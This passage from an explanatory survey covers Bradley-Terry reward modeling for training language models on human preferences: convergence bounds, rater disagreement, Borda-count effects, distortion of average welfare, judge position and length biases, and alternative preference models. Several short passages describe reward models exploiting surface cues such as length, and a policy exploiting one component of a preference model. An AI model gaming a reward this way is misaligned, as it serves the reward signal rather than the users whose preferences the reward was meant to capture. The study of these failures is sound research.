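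In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SE-POPO's practical gain was small. After three rounds, it won 73.3 percent of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 73.0 percent for the best earlier exploration method and 72.4 percent for a method without deliberate exploration. The experiments left out part of the bonus because it was too slow to compute. A separate test supported the paper's explanation of the problem. When the original model supplied the second answer, the policy's rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds, but they kept rising when the current policy supplied both answers.

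### Neural reward models

In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Most of the theory doesn't cover this:

| Result | Assumed form | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, main bound | Reward linear in the features | Fixed |
| Li and Xu | Reward linear in the features | Fixed |
| Chen and colleagues, main theorem | Winning chance linear in the features | Fixed |
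| *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* | Reward is a smooth function of the features | Fixed |
| Zhu and colleagues, extension | Reward is a smooth function of all the weights | Can change in training |

The bound for the extension in the last row is much weaker because it contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. This term depends on how strongly the reward function curves as the weights change. Zhu and colleagues left open how to remove it, but they showed that, with unlimited data, the true weights still minimise the training loss.

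Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton took a different approach in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They keep the features fixed, as the output of a language model, but let a neural network turn them into a reward. If the true reward function is smooth enough and training comes close to the best possible fit, the error in the predicted winning chances falls, up to logarithms, in proportion to

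```
n^( -s / (s + p) )
```

where s is larger for smoother functions. This was the first such bound for BTL reward models, and it shows that the method converges. It says little about how fast that happens with realistic numbers of features. If s = 4 and p = 4, four times as many comparisons halve the bound. If s = 4 and p = 4,000, halving it takes about 10^301 times as many. Real reward models learn from far less data, possibly because the features of meaningful answers vary in far fewer than p directions, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

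*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also drops the linearity assumption and bounds how much reward is lost by relying on the fitted network. The bound is tighter under a condition that limits how many comparisons are close calls. An analyst can check this condition using the estimated win probabilities. Close calls are a problem here because they make it hard to tell which answer is better, even though they are the most informative comparisons for estimating the size of a reward difference.

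### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model used only to identify the best answer doesn't need accurate rewards, as long as it learns some increasing transformation of the true reward. They call this requirement order consistency and show that the BTL likelihood is one of several training objectives that satisfy it. Another uses an off-the-shelf binary classifier. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and concluded that classifiers are a viable and more flexible alternative.

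They also question the custom of comparing only answers to the same prompt. The model doesn't require this once rewards depend on features, and they argue that comparisons across prompts can train a better reward model. Such pairs can also cover features that would cancel out in same-prompt comparisons.

The right order is enough for a system that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is not enough for the usual kind of policy training, in which the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength β. The best policy then multiplies the original odds between two answers by

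```
exp( reward difference / β )
```

With β = 0.5, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. If the reward model has the order right but doubles every reward, the factor becomes 55. A developer can correct this by doubling β, but no choice of β corrects a model that exaggerates some differences and understates others, so the bounds on the size of the error still matter for this kind of training.

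## Where do human preference data break the assumptions?

The guarantees for reward models assume that all raters share one set of scores, that their answers are independent, that win probabilities follow the logistic curve, and that nobody selected the pairs or labels based on the comparison outcomes. Preference data for language models violate all four assumptions. Some violations only add noise, whose effect shrinks with more data, but others cause bias, so the estimates converge to the wrong values as the data grow.

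### How often do raters disagree?

For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social skills, three annotators gave each comparison one of four labels. All three chose the same label for 39 percent of the comparisons, and each chose a different label for 8 percent. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71 percent of the time. They agreed more on law and regulation than on the arts.

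Some of this disagreement is noise, because people don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days. When they had first called one answer much better, they chose it again 74 percent of the time. For slight preferences, they did so in only 17 of 29 cases. The BTL model allows for such inconsistency, and its effect averages out with more judgments.

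Differences in taste don't average out in this way. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two data sets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters favoured different answers, and not all by a slight margin, in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Different tastes in length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, different readings of a vague prompt in 20 and 22 percent, and errors in the answers in only 14 and 24 percent.

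### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 70 percent of raters mildly prefer answer A to answer B, and 30 percent strongly prefer B. Each rater follows the BTL model exactly, with these scores:

| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| C | −3 | 2 | −1.5 |

Leave C aside for the moment. A majority rater picks A 73 percent of the time, and a minority rater picks it 2 percent of the time. The share of comparisons that A wins is therefore

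```
0.7 × 0.731  +  0.3 × 0.018   =   0.517
```

The fitted reward puts A ahead by log(0.517/0.483) = 0.07, although B's average score is higher by 0.5. About 3,300 comparisons are enough to establish A's lead, and more would only confirm it. Even a much stronger preference among the minority would not help B, because minority raters already pick B nearly every time. (The average treats a point of score as worth the same to every rater, which comparisons can't test.)

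We can now add C, which the majority dislikes and the minority places between A and B. A beats C 72 percent of the time, and B beats C 93 percent of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Borda totals are 1.24 for A, 1.41 for B and 0.35 for C. The fitted reward now puts B ahead of A by 0.27, even though no rater's preference between A and B has changed. B gains because both groups prefer it to C, whereas the minority usually prefers C to A.

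A still wins most of its comparisons against each of the other two answers, so this is the failure of Borda count described earlier. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it as a known weakness of BTL training. Here it happens to favour the answer with the higher average score.

The ranking also depends on which pairs are sampled and who rates them. A returns to first place if more than 75 percent of the comparisons are between A and B. If A and B are the only answers, B takes the lead when minority raters supply 33 percent of the comparisons instead of 30.

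### Pooled training as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that when BTL training pools the choices of raters with different preferences, it ranks answers by their Borda count.

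They also showed that if raters always pick the answer they value more, an answer's Borda count is essentially the average, over raters, of the share of answers that the rater values less. The count therefore depends only on how each rater ranks the answers. A rater who finds B vastly better than A adds no more to B's lead than one who finds it slightly better, unless they rank other answers between the two.

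Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

Pooled training ranks answers by their average value if raters' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. Divisive answers violate the same-distribution requirement because opinions about them vary more. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

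Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, majority raters could put A back in first place by claiming to prefer C to B.

### How much average welfare can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss by a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability 1/(1+exp(−β(u_x − u_y))), where u is that person's utility and β measures how reliably choices follow it. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

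```
D  =  (β/2) × (1 + e^(-β)) / (1 - e^(-β))
```

when there are many answers. If people pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1 percent of the time, β is 4.6 and D is 2.34.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. With β = 4.6, suppose 19 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. In any comparison, both answers are then equally likely to win, so no amount of comparison data can identify the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others.

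BTL training has a weaker guarantee. If nothing limits how far the policy can move from the original model, the distortion of BTL training is at most D², or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the best achievable. The gap is small when choices are noisy, since even D² is only 1.17 at β = 1.

Limiting how far the policy may move can make the distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues constructed a case with three answers in which the distortion grows exponentially with β. Raters see one answer about e^β times as often as either of the other two, but the policy can hardly ever use it and must choose between the other two. The fitted reward matches the frequent comparisons and puts this rarely compared pair in the wrong order. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

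These are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on raters seeing answers very different from those the original model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the original model itself, as in the standard procedure.

### Many answers from a few people

A pool of 16 experts judged the research reports, so each supplied about 1,060 labels on average. Labels from the same expert reflect the same tastes, so they are not independent.

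Suppose people differ in how many points of score they add for a longer answer, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 16 experts then has a standard error of at least 0.5/√16 = 0.125, however many pairs each expert judges. If all 16,953 labels came from nearly even comparisons of a long answer with a short one, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.015, about eight times too small. Only adding raters can reduce this extra noise. If the raters' tastes also differ systematically from those of the eventual users, the result is biased too.

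### Winning chances that no scores can reproduce

Pooled choices can violate the logistic formula even if every rater obeys it. In the example with three answers, the pooled log-odds are 0.07 for A against B and 2.60 for B against C. Under the BTL model, the log-odds for A against C would be their sum, 2.67, but they are only 0.96.

Pooling can also create majority cycles, where most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No reward model can represent such a cycle. If three raters each rank three answers at random, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6 percent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broader family of random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Real raters agree more than random ones,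 though, and a cycle among poor answers need not affect which answer comes first.

The order in which a rater sees two answers can also affect the choice, particularly when the rater is a language model. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), language models judging overall quality saw every pair in both orders. They chose whichever answer came first in 16.4 percent of the pairs, and whichever came second in 5.4 percent. Showing each answer first half the time removes the advantage but shrinks the estimated differences between scores. For example, if appearing first adds 1 to an answer's score, an answer that is truly better by 1 wins 88 percent of the time when shown first and 50 percent when shown second. Its average win rate of 69 percent corresponds to a difference of only 0.80. More data won't correct this shrinkage, although it doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

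Shuffling the order of answers can't remove length bias, because an answer is just as long in either position. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, found almost no position effect among human judges but a length bias of 12.9 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for model judges. When people in *PRIMEAPE* called a comparison a tie and a model judge did not, the model picked the longer answer 69 percent of the time. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's choice differed from the human choice in 419 cases, and in 248 of them it picked a long answer over the concise one that people had chosen.

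Reward models learn such habits from their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that exploit surface cues because the cues predict the chosen answer in the training set. More data of the same kind would only help a model learn the cues more precisely.

### Pairs and labels that depend on outcomes

Developers often choose new pairs based on earlier results, for example by comparing answers from the latest policy. If the BTL model holds, this need not cause lasting bias, because the probability of each new outcome still depends only on the two scores. Discarding a comparison because of its own outcome is more harmful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples on which raters disagreed strongly.

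A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose three raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. If each rater picks the better answer with probability p, that answer wins a share

```
p³ / (p³ + (1-p)³)
```

of the pairs that remain. This exactly triples every difference in scores. An answer that 70 percent of raters prefer appears to win 93 percent of the time. With five raters per pair, the differences would be five times too large, so mixing the two kinds of pair would distort their relative sizes.

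Replacing individual labels with a majority vote has a milder effect, raising 70 percent to 78. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in trained reward models. On MultiPref pairs where raters largely agreed, a BTL model trained on majority votes gave its preferred answer an average 79 percent chance of winning, compared with 67 percent for a model trained on the individual labels.

The choice of candidate answers can also hide what raters want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same prompts. Along two broad dimensions of values, the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. If both answers in a pair express the same values, the choice between them doesn't show which values the rater prefers, and collecting more such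 pairs doesn't help. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values did help, raising the share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values from 15 to 60 percent.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when the BTL model is false, training finds the scores whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each pair is weighted by how often raters compare it, which is why more comparisons between A and B put A back in first place.

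### Is the fitted model good enough?

BTL training can be defended even if its assumptions fail. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only needs to get the order right. A false model may also still be a useful approximation, and Pukdee and colleagues show in what sense the fitted scores are the best available.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that BTL training predicts individual choices almost as well as a reward model that also estimates how much raters disagree about each answer. BTL training on majority votes predicted raters' preferences correctly 66.3 percent of the time on MultiPref and 68.3 percent on HelpSteer2. The other model did only 0.1 percentage points better on each.

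But the BTL rewards were no better than chance at distinguishing divisive pairs from those raters agreed on, scoring 0.46 and 0.48 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Policy training therefore pushes the language model towards one answer about as strongly when raters are split as when they agree.

The argument from order also assumes there is one right order. That is reasonable when raters want the same thing and differ only through noise, as when they are looking for the correct solution to a problem. But in the two-group example, a majority vote favours A and average welfare favours B. BTL training agrees with neither rule consistently, because adding C changes which option it scores highest.

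### Alternatives to a single reward

One remedy is to give different people different answers. In the example, showing each group its own favourite yields an average score of 1.9, compared with 1.2 if everyone gets B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposed a method for known groups, which may overlap. As the data grow, the method achieves a distortion of at most D for every group at once. The number of comparisons needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

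They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which looks for a single policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues had shown that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, D, for the population as a whole, but this guarantee doesn't extend to each group within it.

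If the groups are unknown, an analyst can try to infer them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fitted a mixture of BTL models to language models' choices and recovered separate, consistent orderings behind apparent cycles. For human raters, a short list of motives may explain most choices. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people explained their choices between answers, and 21 categories of preference covered more than 90 percent of the reasons. But the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues still applies to anonymous raters who each make one comparison. Learning about types of rater requires several answers from the same person or other information about that person.

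Another approach is to estimate a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a data set in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1 percent of cases. One of their distributional models reduced this to 13.4 percent when they ranked answers by the bottom 1 percent of each answer's distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, against 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

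The improvement came from this caution. When the same model ranked answers by their average, it did worse (32.1 percent) than the ordinary model. Caution helps when the minority's objection is the one that matters. It would not help the low-income students, because the lowest scores for an answer about Pell Grants come from users who find it irrelevant.

General preference models drop the single score. The simplest version places each answer on a circle and makes the log-odds that one beats another proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each is favored over the next by the same margin. Larger versions combine several circles, which may capture different aspects of quality.

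Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, used three circles to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their method keeps the circles separate, puts them on a common scale, and intervenes if the policy starts to exploit one of them. The trained model's length-corrected win rate against a fixed opponent, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, was 56.5 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for a model trained by a similar method with a BTL reward.

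Replacing the BTL reward with a general preference model was not enough by itself to raise the length-corrected win rate. When Umer and colleagues made this change in two older training methods, the rate fell from 42.6 to 39.5 percent with one and from 40.4 to 39.0 percent with the other. The answers also became longer, by nearly two-thirds with the second method.
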